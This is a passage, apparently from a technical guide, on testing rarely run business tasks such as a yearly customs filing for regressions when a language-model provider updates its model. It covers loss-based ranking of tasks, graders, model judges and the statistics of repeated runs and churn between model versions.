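A thorough search may produce more tasks than anyone can afford to test. Ranking them by frequency would put the customs file last. A better ranking estimates what would happen if each task broke:

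expected loss = D × [q × S + (1 − q) × C]

D is the number of customers who depend on the task, and q is the chance that a customer notices the fault before it does harm. S is that customer's cost of getting the work done another way, and C is the cost if nobody notices in time. A good substitute makes S small. If there is none, S includes the cost of missing the deadline.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody spots the freight company's misplaced minus signs before filing. A clerk could then redo the file by hand for $200, while a wrong filing costs $20,000. The expected loss is 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 20,000, or $18,020. Here is the same calculation for five tasks at the accounting-software company, whose customers include the freight company. All the figures are invented.

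| Task | Runs a year | D | q | S | C | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing emails | 900,000 | 380 | 95% | $5 | $50 | $2,755 |
| Sorting receipts | 500,000 | 300 | 90% | $20 | $150 | $9,900 |
| Latvian claims files | 200 | 1 | 70% | $15,000 | $60,000 | $28,500 |
| Birthday verses | 40 | 25 | 90% | $0 | $10 | $25 |
| Customs file | 1 | 1 | 10% | $200 | $20,000 | $18,020 |

The tasks, from most to least frequent, are emails, receipts, claims files, verses and the customs file. Ranking them by expected loss puts the claims files first and the customs file second, followed by receipts, emails and verses. The verses are rare too, but they rank last because hardly anything depends on them.

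The inputs are guesses, so only large differences between scores mean much. If the insurer's fallback cost $2,000 instead of $15,000, the claims files would score $19,400, close enough to the customs file's score that the company should treat the two as equal. Money is also a poor measure of some harms, so a task that helps set a drug dose belongs at the top of the list whatever its score.

The formula leaves out the chance that an update breaks the task, which is hard to know in advance. Xu and Wu's results suggest giving extra weight to tasks with strict format rules, such as the claims files and the customs file. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 13.3% of the instruction-following items got reliably worse, compared with 4.4% of the knowledge questions. Xu and Wu had picked tests that were neither too easy nor too hard for the models, so those percentages won't apply to real tasks.

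The formula also shows where a cheap precaution would help more than a test. If the software company warned the freight company to check the minus signs, and the warning raised the chance of noticing a fault from 10% to 90%, the expected loss would fall from $18,020 to $2,180. The clerk's ability to redo the file by hand reduces the loss only if somebody notices that the file is wrong.

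## Writing tests and graders for tasks that seldom run

A test for a rare task needs a case to run and a grader, which is the program, person or other model that decides whether the output is acceptable. The freight company already has most of a case because it kept last January's ledger and the file that the customs office accepted.

### Turning last year's run into a test

The company should put everything it saved from that run, including the prompt and settings, in a folder that nobody edits, and add the office's format rules as they stood that January. It also has to keep everything else the model can see the same. If the program adds the current date to the prompt, a test in June might produce a file with June in its header, which would differ from the accepted file even if the model still works correctly. The test should supply the January date instead.

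Tools need the same treatment. If the model looks up exchange rates during the task, a live lookup in June returns June's rates, which changes every converted amount. The test should return the rates that the January run received. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes this method as "mock replay", in which a new model works through an old case with the recorded tool results. If the new model looks up a rate that the old one didn't, there is no recorded result to return, and the test should stop so that a person can review it.

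A test can't detect a change in a component if it replays that component's recorded output instead of running it. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, recorded six small incidents, such as a refund of the wrong size, and repaired the tool at fault in each. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to see which their tests would detect. Tests that ran the tool live detected 51 of the changes, while tests that replayed every step detected none because the changed code never ran. A test of a model update therefore has to run the model live, along with any program that reads its output.

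Most of the changes that the live tests missed made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from those recordings could have found them. The experiment used simulated models, so it shows how replay works, not how real models behave after an update. The freight company would have the same problem if it relied on a single recording. Last January's ledger might have contained two credits in 600 lines, and a model could get both right by luck. The company can make ten variants of the ledger, such as one with mostly credits, one with a credit on the last line, one with an amount over a million, and one with a comma in a customer's name. It has to work out the correct file for each, but that usually means editing a few lines of the accepted one.

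An accepted file can still contain mistakes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) revised 27 of the 300 reference answers in a tax benchmark after correcting a rule that stops one line of the form from going below zero. Those revisions could change a model's score by up to nine percentage points. If the customs office overlooked an error last January, a new model that gets the entry right will fail the test. Someone who knows the format should check the file before the company freezes it as the reference.

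The test should also cover the whole chain, including the program that reads the file. Some authorities provide such a program for testing. Each year the US tax authority, the IRS, opens a test system to companies that make tax software, as described in its *Publication 1436* (2025). Developers electronically submit a handful of invented returns. The system checks the structure of each file and then applies the tax rules, and developers must fix every violation before they can take part in the filing season. The IRS warns that its returns don't cover every possible condition, and it lets developers add their own.

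If the customs office offers nothing similar, the company can write a short program that reads the file as the office does and prints the total the office would record. Like the office, the program would ignore a minus sign in front of an amount.

### Three obstacles to ordinary regression testing

An ordinary regression test runs a program on a fixed input and fails if the result is no longer correct. In their study of toxic comments, begun in 2023, Ma and colleagues identified three reasons this works badly for language models.

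The first problem is that it is unclear what counts as correct behavior after an update. Across the updates Ma and colleagues studied, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Even updates that raised overall accuracy almost always broke at least one item that had worked before. If every item were a separate test, nearly every update would fail. Ma and colleagues suggest testing groups of similar items, called slices, and raising an alarm only when a slice's score falls by more than a set threshold. A yearly task has only one real item, so the company's variants of it have to serve as its slice. The threshold should depend on how much harm a failure would do. A website can tolerate a few more misjudged comments, but one wrong customs filing is expensive.

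Results also depend on the prompt. In 55% of the updates, some prompts did better and others did worse on the same data. On one data set, a detailed instruction beat the other three prompts on four models in a row, but on the newest model it scored 8.7 points lower than a prompt with two worked examples. A failed test may mean the prompt needs rewriting, and the company should keep its old prompts in case one works better with the new model.

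The remaining obstacle is randomness, which means that each case has to run several times on both versions.

For many rare tasks, correctness is easier to define than it was for toxic comments, where people disagree about what counts as toxic. A customs format, for example, has written rules. A program can check most of them and applies the same standard until somebody edits it, so it should do as much of the grading as possible.

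### Checks that a program can do

The simplest check is whether the output follows the required structure, or schema. The file must open, and every field must have the right name and type. This check would have caught the error in shaun vd's account, where GPT-4.1 renamed one of a company's output fields to "urgency_level". It would probably miss the freight company's misplaced minus signs, since many schemas accept any valid number.

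The next checks are exact rules. The file should have one line for each ledger entry, every amount should match, and every credit should end in a minus sign. The total the customs office would book should equal the ledger's total.

A grader should accept the same formats as the software that reads the output. The grader in *kw-bench* (2026), a benchmark that includes work on European sales tax, accepts both German and English number separators. That is fair for testing whether a model understands the tax, but a tax office's software may accept only one of them.

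Small tolerances can hide real errors too. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers line by line with 51 US tax returns from a conventional tax program. In one case, Claude Opus 4 used the percentage for each income bracket to calculate a tax of $2,789. The IRS requires a lookup table for incomes of that size, and the table gives $2,792. A grader that allowed a difference of $5 would have accepted the wrong answer.

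The grader needs testing as well. *kw-bench* reports what lazy answers would score: 0 for an empty answer, 0.20 for marking everything as an error and 0.27 for trusting every return. The freight company can test its own grader in the same way, by checking that it passes the accepted file and rejects copies with a missing line, a changed amount or the minus signs in front of the amounts.

If the rules are precise enough to grade a file, a program may be able to produce the file by following them. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the TaxCalcBench cases. GPT-6 got 38% of the returns completely right when it did the calculations itself, and 66% with web search. When they had it write a program from the tax forms and instructions, and correct the program against a separate set of returns, the program got every return in the test right.

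An ordinary program doesn't change when a provider updates its model. The freight company could have a model write a converter for the customs file, test the converter thoroughly, and stop using a model for the task. The company would still have to update the converter whenever the format changed. This also doesn't work for tasks that require judgment, such as summarizing a year of complaints.

### Relations between two outputs

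When nobody knows the right answer, or working it out takes too much effort, a tester can still check whether two outputs have the right relation to each other. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, worked with tax experts to write 16 such relations for US returns. In a simple example, if two taxpayers differ only in age, the older one's refund should be at least as large as the younger one's.

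They generated thousands of pairs of invented taxpayers and ran them through several yearly versions of OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program. The 2018 and 2019 versions passed every case for two rules about a credit for low earners. The 2020 version failed nearly every case for one rule and every case for the other, because it didn't properly check who was eligible. OpenTaxSolver is conventional software, but this was a regression in a yearly task, and they found it without having to calculate the correct return for any taxpayer.

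The freight company could change a charge of $120 in its ledger to a credit of $120 and run the task again. The total that the customs office would book should fall by $240. If the model puts the minus sign in front of the amount, the office's software ignores it and the total stays the same. Some relations would miss this fault. For example, doubling every amount should double the total, and it would even if all the minus signs were in the wrong place.

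*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) uses relations to compare successive versions of a model. The tool makes a fixed set of pairs, such as a sentence and a copy with extra spaces, and measures how often each version treats the two as it should. It counts a pair only if both versions classify the original sentence correctly, so the old version's mistakes don't count as regressions.

They tried it on four versions of a BERT-type classifier, a small language model that sorts text into categories. Three updates linked the versions: retraining, distillation into a smaller model, and quantization. Nine combinations of data and relations gave 27 reports, in which the tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. All 16 involved typing errors or changes to spacing or capitalization.

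After one retraining, accuracy on a test of logical inference rose from 46% to 73%. But the model kept its answer despite extra spaces on 45% of matched pairs, down from 69%. The first version was weak, since random guessing among the test's three labels would score about 33%. Hossain and colleagues also didn't examine whether the flagged changes would matter to users. The comparison should also work for large language models, which are far more complex than these classifiers, because it needs only the models' answers.

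### Human review and model judges

No program can check whether a year-end letter to donors has the right tone. A person has to read it, which is practical for a task that runs once a year. If an update means reading 20 letters at five minutes each, the review takes under two hours. The reviewer shouldn't know which model version wrote which letter.

Reviewers also need written rules for borderline cases. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how three assessors at Verint, which makes customer-service software, disagreed about an answer that listed only two of four possible welfare benefits. They first tried to penalize an omission only if it would cause the user a problem, but found this too hard to apply. They settled on a simpler rule: if the question asks for a list, a missing item makes the answer wrong. Such decisions are especially worth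 recording for a yearly task, because next year's reviewer may be a different person.

If there are too many outputs to read, a model can grade them. This should be the last choice, partly because providers update the model judge too. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested the effect of such updates in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. They had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the results with human grades from 2019 and 2020. They used the same two prompts for every version. UMBRELA asks for a grade directly, while EXAM asks how well the passage answers each question on a list and converts those ratings into a grade.

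Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini had opposite effects under the two prompts:

| Human grades | Prompt | Exact agreement, GPT-4o Mini | Exact agreement, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | UMBRELA | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| 2019 | EXAM | 39.0% | 45.1% |
| 2020 | UMBRELA | 60.3% | 38.7% |
| 2020 | EXAM | 50.4% | 51.4% |

When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini under UMBRELA, 28.0% of all the passages graded went from right to wrong. Yu and colleagues describe this figure as a share of the older model's correct grades, but agreement fell by about 21 points, which is only possible if it is a share of all passages. GPT-4o Mini was right on about 58% of the passages, so GPT-5 Mini got nearly half of those wrong. Smaller updates did less damage, with a corresponding figure of 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. These results cover only one kind of judging, and other kinds may be more or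 less stable.

A judge can also stop distinguishing good work from bad while appearing to work normally. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive models score research proposals. After an update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, the judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a different, specific explanation for each.

Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge on a small fixed set of examples before using it, which takes about 200 calls. If the new judge no longer separates good examples from bad, the team shouldn't use it. If it ranks the examples differently from the old judge, the team should either keep the old one or rescore everything with the new one. If the scores have only shifted up or down, adjusting the scale may be enough. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the thresholds need more testing.

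If the examples also have human grades, they help distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the tested model. The saved answers never change, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed (Li, 2026, *Who Drifted*). Li's method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 trials of an actual version change. For a yearly task, the team can run this check just before the judge grades a new version. The team should avoid replacing the judge and the tested model at the same time. If the old judge is no longer available, the new one should first regrade the old version's saved outputs.

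### How Verint replaced a retiring model

Casey and colleagues combined several of these graders when Claude 3 Haiku was approaching retirement. Verint used it in a system that answers questions for call-center staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Choose candidate models that meet the company's requirements for bias, privacy, licensing and cost.
2. Drop any that can't reliably produce the required output format. Both of OpenAI's open-weight candidates failed here. Qwen3-32B also had trouble until Verint added examples to the prompt.
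3. Run the test sets, count how often each model answers "I don't know", and compare its correctness with the old model's.
4. Drop models that are slower, decline to answer significantly more often or are measurably less correct.
5. Check the style of the answers. If a change to the prompt is needed, repeat the tests with the new prompt.
6. Choose one or more of the remaining models to cover every region and type of input, taking price and quality into account.

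Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for processing files.

The test sets contained 451 questions, with 200 from each of two public collections and 51 of Verint's own. The assessors graded 146 answers by hand to measure how often the automatic grader, a prompt running on Claude Sonnet 4, made mistakes. They then dropped one public collection because its sample contained too few wrong answers to measure how often the grader accepted them. Anyone who calibrates a grader for a rare task will face the same problem if the old model nearly always succeeds, and may have to write some wrong answers deliberately.

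On Verint's own questions, they estimated that the grader passed 90.5% of correct answers, its true positive rate (TPR). It also passed 37.5% of wrong ones, its false positive rate (FPR). If p is the real share of correct answers, the share that the grader passes is:

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives a correction that statisticians have used since 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to model judges:

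p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The grader passed 81.9% of Qwen3-32B's answers, so:

p = (0.819 − 0.375) / (0.905 − 0.375) = 0.444 / 0.530 = 0.84

The grader passed 73.5% of Nova 2 Lite's answers, but the formula gives 68%. The gap between the two models grows from about 8 points to 16, because a grader that passes many wrong answers brings the scores of good and bad models closer together.

Casey and colleagues published much lower estimates, 60.8% and 55.9%, because they used a Bayesian calculation. It repeatedly draws plausible values for the two error rates and works out how likely each answer is to be correct, given the grader's verdict. This shows how uncertain the comparison is, but the calculation starts by assuming that every answer is as likely to be wrong as right, which pulls all the estimates toward 50%. The assessors found 40 of 54 answers to Verint's own questions correct, or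 74%, which fits the simple formula better. Both methods rank the models in the same order, so Verint's choice probably stands.

The simple formula has weaknesses too. The false positive rate comes from only 14 wrong answers, and its 90% interval runs from 19.1% to 57.7%. Using those two values instead of 37.5% gives estimates of 88% and 74% for Qwen3-32B. The formula also fails if a grader passes wrong answers about as often as correct ones. Another automatic measure that Casey and colleagues tried passed 81.0% of correct answers and 81.2% of wrong ones, so the formula would divide by almost zero.

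Both calculations also assume that the grader makes the same mistakes with every model. If a new model's wrong answers are more convincing, the grader will pass more of them, so the sample that people grade should include answers from the new model. A program that always checks the customs file correctly has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so p equals q and needs no correction.

Verint's 451 questions are a weak test of rare tasks. Of these, 400 came from public collections unrelated to Verint's customers. If the other 51 were a random sample of chats, they would have only a 0.5% chance of including a kind of question that makes up one in 10,000 chats, even though that kind would come up about 530 times a month. All the tests were also in English, although the system supports several languages. The procedure could protect a rare task only if that task had its own test set.

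### How tests go stale, and who maintains them

The rules of a yearly task often change between runs. In tax year 2020, for example, married Americans who filed separate returns couldn't claim the credit for low earners, but in 2021 they could. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues had to rewrite their test of this rule, because a correct program would have failed the old test. File formats can change even within a year. The IRS says several versions of its schemas and rules may be in use at once for tax year 2026.

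The freight company therefore needs two test cases. One keeps last year's ledger with last year's rules. The prompt should include those rules, since a newer model may have learned the new ones. The other case uses this year's rules. If the old case fails after an update, the update is the likely cause. If only the new case fails, the company should look first at the rule change and the prompt.

A grader can become outdated even if nobody changes it. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a model judge can drift away from what people want because the cases or the policies have changed. A program that checks for a particular format also becomes outdated when the customs office stops using that format.

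Microsoft's *Track quality over time* advises teams to refresh an evaluation and add harder prompts when the same ones keep passing. That makes sense for a team trying to improve a product. For a rare task, a test that has passed after ten updates is still useful, because the eleventh may break the task. A team can add harder cases, but it should delete the old test only when nobody needs the task anymore.

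Each test needs two owners, though one person may fill both roles in a small company. The person who files the customs data knows what a correct file looks like and should approve every change to the expected output. A developer should keep the test running. After each successful January filing, they can add that year's ledger and accepted file to the test while they still remember what was unusual about the filing.

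They should also agree on when to run the test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running tests automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. The test for a yearly task should have a fixed date too, perhaps two months before the deadline, because a provider can change the software around a model without telling anyone.

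A supplier's best test cases belong to its customers, so the accounting-software company from the earlier example can't simply keep the insurer's claims files. It could ask the insurer for an invented file with the same structure, or replace the names and policy numbers before saving a real one. The replacements should keep any unusual features, such as Latvian letters, because the next update may break how the model handles them.

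## Comparing the old and new versions task by task

Suppose the freight company runs its customs test once on each version, and the old one passes while the new one fails. The update may have broken the task, but this result would also occur 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2) if both versions succeeded 80% of the time. The company needs to compare pass probabilities, meaning each version's chance of succeeding on a test case, which it can only estimate by running the test many times.

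### What a single run misses

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary when nothing has changed. They tested three open-weight models in a total of twelve setups. Each setup tried to fix the same 500 real software bugs ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. Within a setup, the best and worst of the ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Half the setups used a temperature of zero, which should make a model choose the most probable token every time, but their scores varied at least as much as those of the other setups.

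Results on individual tasks are less stable than the totals. In one setup, a model called DeepSWE-preview fixed an average of 34.4% of the bugs per round. Given five tries, it fixed 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. On 37% of the bugs, then, some tries worked and others failed, and someone who runs a task once a year sees the result of only one try.

Xu and Wu ran 900 test items 50 times each on three newer models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared every pair of versions to check what single runs would have revealed. In total, they found 202 cases of an item getting reliably worse. When they picked one random run from each version, only 87 of those cases appeared as a right answer turning wrong. The single runs also showed 88 right answers turning wrong on items that hadn't reliably got worse, including eight that had improved.

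### How many runs a task needs

Say the old version passes ten runs out of ten and the new one passes six. If the version made no difference, there would be a 4.3% chance that all four failures among the 20 runs came from the new version. Fisher's exact test also counts the equally likely case in which all four came from the old version, which doubles this to a p-value of 0.087. The usual standard requires a p-value below 0.05, so a fall from 10/10 to 6/10 isn't significant, while a fall to 5/10 is (p = 0.033).

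Ten runs are therefore enough only for severe breaks. If a task's pass probability fell from 95% to 40%, ten runs on each version would give a significant result 63% of the time. If it fell to 80%, they would do so only about 2% of the time. The standard formula for the number of runs on each version is:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

Here a is the old pass probability, b is the new one, and m is their average. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, or chance of detecting the fall, at 80%.

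| Fall in pass probability | Runs needed on each version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | About 435 |
| 95% to 80% | About 75 |
| 95% to 60% | About 21 |
| 95% to 40% | About 10 |

The formula is an approximation, and Fisher's test needs roughly 10% to 35% more runs than it gives.

The new version often passes every run, but it may still fail occasionally. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug safety specialists use this rule for side effects that never appeared during a drug's trials. For small n, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact 95% limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The limit is 26% after 10 runs without a failure, 4% after 75, and 1% after 300.

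The company should run each of its ten ledger variants eight times instead of running one ledger 80 times. It should then check the results for each variant separately, because eight failures on the ledger with a comma in a customer's name need a different fix from eight failures scattered across the ten.

### Saving runs and choosing when to run them

For a short task such as the customs file, 80 runs may cost a few dollars. Long tasks, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools, can cost much more. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a ten-point fall takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 a run, one check of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Even that may be too low, because the formula above gives about 140 runs per version for a fall from 95% to 85%, even with a 20% chance of missing the fall, compared with 10% in *AgentAssay*.

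Testers can save money by checking results as they come in and stopping once they are significant, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14%. To address this, *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends sequential testing, a method long used in medical trials. In the form it uses, the tester decides in advance how many times to check and applies the same stricter threshold each time, which for five checks is a p-value of about 0.016. If the new model version fails its first ten runs and the old one passes all ten, the tester can skip the other 65. Testers can also stop when further runs are unlikely to reveal a meaningful difference. Bhardwaj reports that another sequential method cut the number of runs by 78%.

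A test that stops early or runs out of money may not show whether the new version is worse. Bhardwaj therefore allows a verdict of "inconclusive" as well as "pass" and "fail". Without it, a team will tend to record "we found no significant regression" as a pass, even after only five runs.

The timing of the runs matters too. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave models 30 mechanics problems that had no valid solution and counted how many each model rejected. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three rounds, while the older Opus 4.8 rejected seven in a single round. In a new round about a day later, Opus 5 rejected 12 and Opus 4.8 rejected nine. The prompts, the reported model name and the program that sent the requests were unchanged. Yang and Wang can't say whether the service had changed or Opus 5 varies more than the first three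 rounds had shown.

Comparing the two versions on a single day can show a large improvement that later runs do not reproduce. A tester can reduce this risk by alternating between the versions over several days and recording the time of each run. A temporary fault in software that both versions share will then affect both, while a change to only one version should appear as a jump in its results partway through the test.

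### False alarms across many tasks

A company that tests 200 unchanged tasks at the 5% level will get about ten false alarms to investigate, about five of which will look like regressions. Fisher's test gives fewer false alarms when tasks nearly always pass, because its p-values change in large steps.

The strictest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tasks. With 200 tasks, an alarm then requires a p-value of 0.00025, and with only ten runs per version, a task that used to pass 10/10 would have to fall to 1/10. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is gentler because it limits the share of alarms that are false, instead of trying to prevent every false alarm. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with this limit:

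0.05 × k / number of tasks

For 200 tasks, the limits are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075 and so on. The tester finds the last p-value in the list that is within its limit, then raises an alarm for that task and every task ranked before it. If this produces 20 alarms, about one should be false on average.

With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. After 10,000 runs on each version, a fall in pass rate from 95% to 94% has a p-value of about 0.002. Testers therefore also set a minimum effect size. Xu and Wu counted an item as changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points. The exact figure made little difference to their results. On the instruction-following test, 14.0% of items got worse between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with a ten-point minimum, and 12.7% with a 25-point minimum. For the customs file, though, a 20-point minimum would be far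 too high, since it would miss a fall from 99% to 85%.

The random splitting used to check log probabilities can also test this whole procedure, including its thresholds. In this label-permutation check, Xu and Wu pooled each item's 100 results from the two versions and split them at random into two sets of 50. They did this 1,000 times for each comparison, rerunning the full procedure each time. The procedure found no changed items in at least 95% of the shuffles, so run-to-run noise can't explain their results. But shuffling can't rule out a timing effect like the one Yang and Wang may have encountered.

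### When a looser threshold is worth it

The 5% level is only a convention. Together with the usual 80% power, it allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss. *Reinterpretation of the results of randomized clinical trials* points out that this treats a miss as only a quarter as serious as a false alarm, but for the customs file a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, argue that testers should choose the threshold that minimizes errors or, where the costs differ, their total cost. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* sets out the calculation, which for an update becomes:

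expected cost = (1 − P) × α × F + P × β × M

P is the chance that the update damaged the task, α is the chance of a false alarm if it didn't, and β is the chance of a miss if it did. F and M are the losses from a false alarm and a miss.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an update has lowered the customs file's pass probability from 95% to 80%. A false alarm costs $200 of a developer's time. A miss makes a bad file 15 points more likely, and each bad file costs $18,020 on average (the estimate from the ranking of tasks by reliance), so a miss costs $2,703. With 20 runs on each version, the company could choose among these rules:

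| Raise an alarm if the new version fails at least | False alarms | Misses | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 more run than the old one | 34% | 10% | $80 |
| 2 more runs | 13% | 23% | $55 |
| 3 more runs | 3% | 41% | $62 |
| 5 more runs | 0.1% | 77% | $105 |

The cheapest rule raises a false alarm after about one in eight harmless updates. Fisher's test at the 5% level would require at least five more failures, which would nearly double the expected cost. A break in the birthday verses costs $25 in total, so not testing them would be cheapest.

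If runs are cheap, adding more is better than loosening the threshold because it reduces both kinds of error. A looser threshold makes most sense when each run is expensive, for example because an expert has to read the output. An alarm should then lead to more runs before anyone cancels the release. Teams should set the threshold before they see any results, or they will be tempted to move it.

Correcting for testing many tasks reduces false alarms but makes real regressions easier to miss. *Optimal alpha reduces error rates in gene expression studies* notes that such corrections imply that false alarms are worse than misses. A company with 200 tasks could apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the 190 that matter least and set a separate threshold for each of the other ten.

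### How many items change between versions

Two studies from 2026 used repeated runs to measure churn, the share of test items whose result changes in either direction. Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* covers small models that run on a single graphics card, and Xu and Wu studied three of OpenAI's flagship models.

Cacioli took 2,000 multiple-choice questions on physics, law, psychology and economics, and ran each ten times on two pairs of models: Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and 3. The average score rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. To decide which questions had really changed, Cacioli borrowed the reliable change index, which psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has moved by more than measurement error:

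reliable change index = (new pass rate − old pass rate) / S

S = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²)

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

SEM is the standard error of measurement for one model. SD is the spread of pass rates across all the questions, and r is the reliability, or how closely the results from one half of each question's runs agree with those from the other half. A question counts as changed if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For Llama, the two standard errors were 0.058 and 0.062, so S was 0.085 and a pass rate had to move by at least 0.167. With ten runs, the number of passes had to change by at least two.

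By this measure, churn was 21% for Llama and 28% for Qwen, with nearly as many losses as gains. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 got worse at law. The questions that changed in one family had almost no connection to those that changed in the other, so a list of what broke in one company's update is little help in finding what broke in another's.

Losses were concentrated among questions that the old version usually answered correctly. After excluding questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, Cacioli had 187 that Llama 3 had answered correctly at least eight times in ten. Of these, 105 got worse and none got better. This is partly because a pass rate near 100% has little room to rise. But people mostly rely on tasks that already work, so their tasks also have more room to get worse than to improve.

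Cacioli also compared the index with a single run of each Llama version at a temperature of zero. The single runs showed no change on 179 of the 425 questions that the index marked as changed, or 42%. They showed a change on 329 questions, but the index had not marked 83 of those, or 25%. The paper's abstract describes the 25% as a share of unchanged items, but 83 questions are only about 5% of the unchanged items.

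These percentages are rough because the index counts changes as reliable too easily on questions of medium difficulty. A question that falls from 7/10 to 5/10 scores −2.35 and counts as reliably worse, although Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.65. This happens because the index uses one value of S for every question, and the many questions that are always right or always wrong lower that value. The paper's counts for Llama are also inconsistent. A churn of 21% is 426 questions, but the gains and losses listed elsewhere in the paper add up to 591.

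Cacioli's permutation check found no more losses for Qwen than chance could produce. However, the check seems to have swapped each question's ten runs between versions as a block. That would randomize the direction of each change but keep its size, so the check can't measure how much of the change is noise. The sizes are better evidence, because among the Qwen questions marked as changed, the median change in pass rate was nine runs in ten, which is far too much for chance.

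Xu and Wu's results are more reliable because they used 50 runs, Fisher's test, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and a minimum effect size. They collected 135,000 answers to 500 knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 instruction-following prompts.

| Update | Test | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
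| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In all nine comparisons, some items got reliably worse, even in the six where the average rose. The losses from successive updates don't simply add up. Moving from GPT-5.5 to Sol worsened performance on 15.0% of the mathematics problems, but moving straight from GPT-5.4 to Sol worsened it on only 5.0%. Even with 50 runs, results for 7.6% to 24.7% of the items remained inconclusive.

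Xu and Wu collected the answers one model at a time over two weeks, so a temporary fault while they were testing one model would count as a difference between versions. Their churn figures also depend on the tests they chose, which were of middling difficulty. In a trial of MMLU-Pro, the collection that Cacioli's questions came from, only two of 30 questions had a pass rate between 10% and 90% on any of the three models. Churn would probably be much lower on such a test.

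### When only the format breaks

Xu and Wu found that the 3.9-point fall in instruction following between GPT-5.5 and Sol nearly disappeared under loose scoring. Out of 15,000 answers, the number that failed only the strict scoring rose from 771 to 1,352, while the number that failed both barely changed, from 4,528 to 4,534.

Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, replaced the search component that finds documents for a model to read and found that losses similarly depended on how success was defined. On questions that need several passages, three newer search methods lost 1.9% to 2.4% of the old method's successes when success meant finding any one relevant passage, and 12.3% to 17.3% when it meant finding all of them.

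For niche formats, this means a provider could test an update, score it in a way most people would find sensible, and see no regression. Popular formats have some protection because many of the programs that read them tolerate small deviations. A format that only one customs office uses may be read by only one program, and if that program is strict, a formatting slip is a complete failure. Xu and Wu's test didn't include customs formats, so their figures don't show how often such formats break.

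Scoring a niche task both strictly and loosely also helps the company choose a fix. If only the strict score falls, the model can still do the work, and a clearer prompt or a short program that corrects the format may be enough. If both scores fall, the company probably needs the old version or a different model.

### A test on business workflows

Benchmark questions are a poor substitute for tasks that people rely on. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* describes a test closer to real work. Toloka, which runs the test commercially, used 711 private workflows from six fields, including airlines, logistics and bank HR. Each model had to look up records, apply a company policy and leave a database in exactly the right state. Toloka ran each workflow five times per model and treated the five runs as one measurement.

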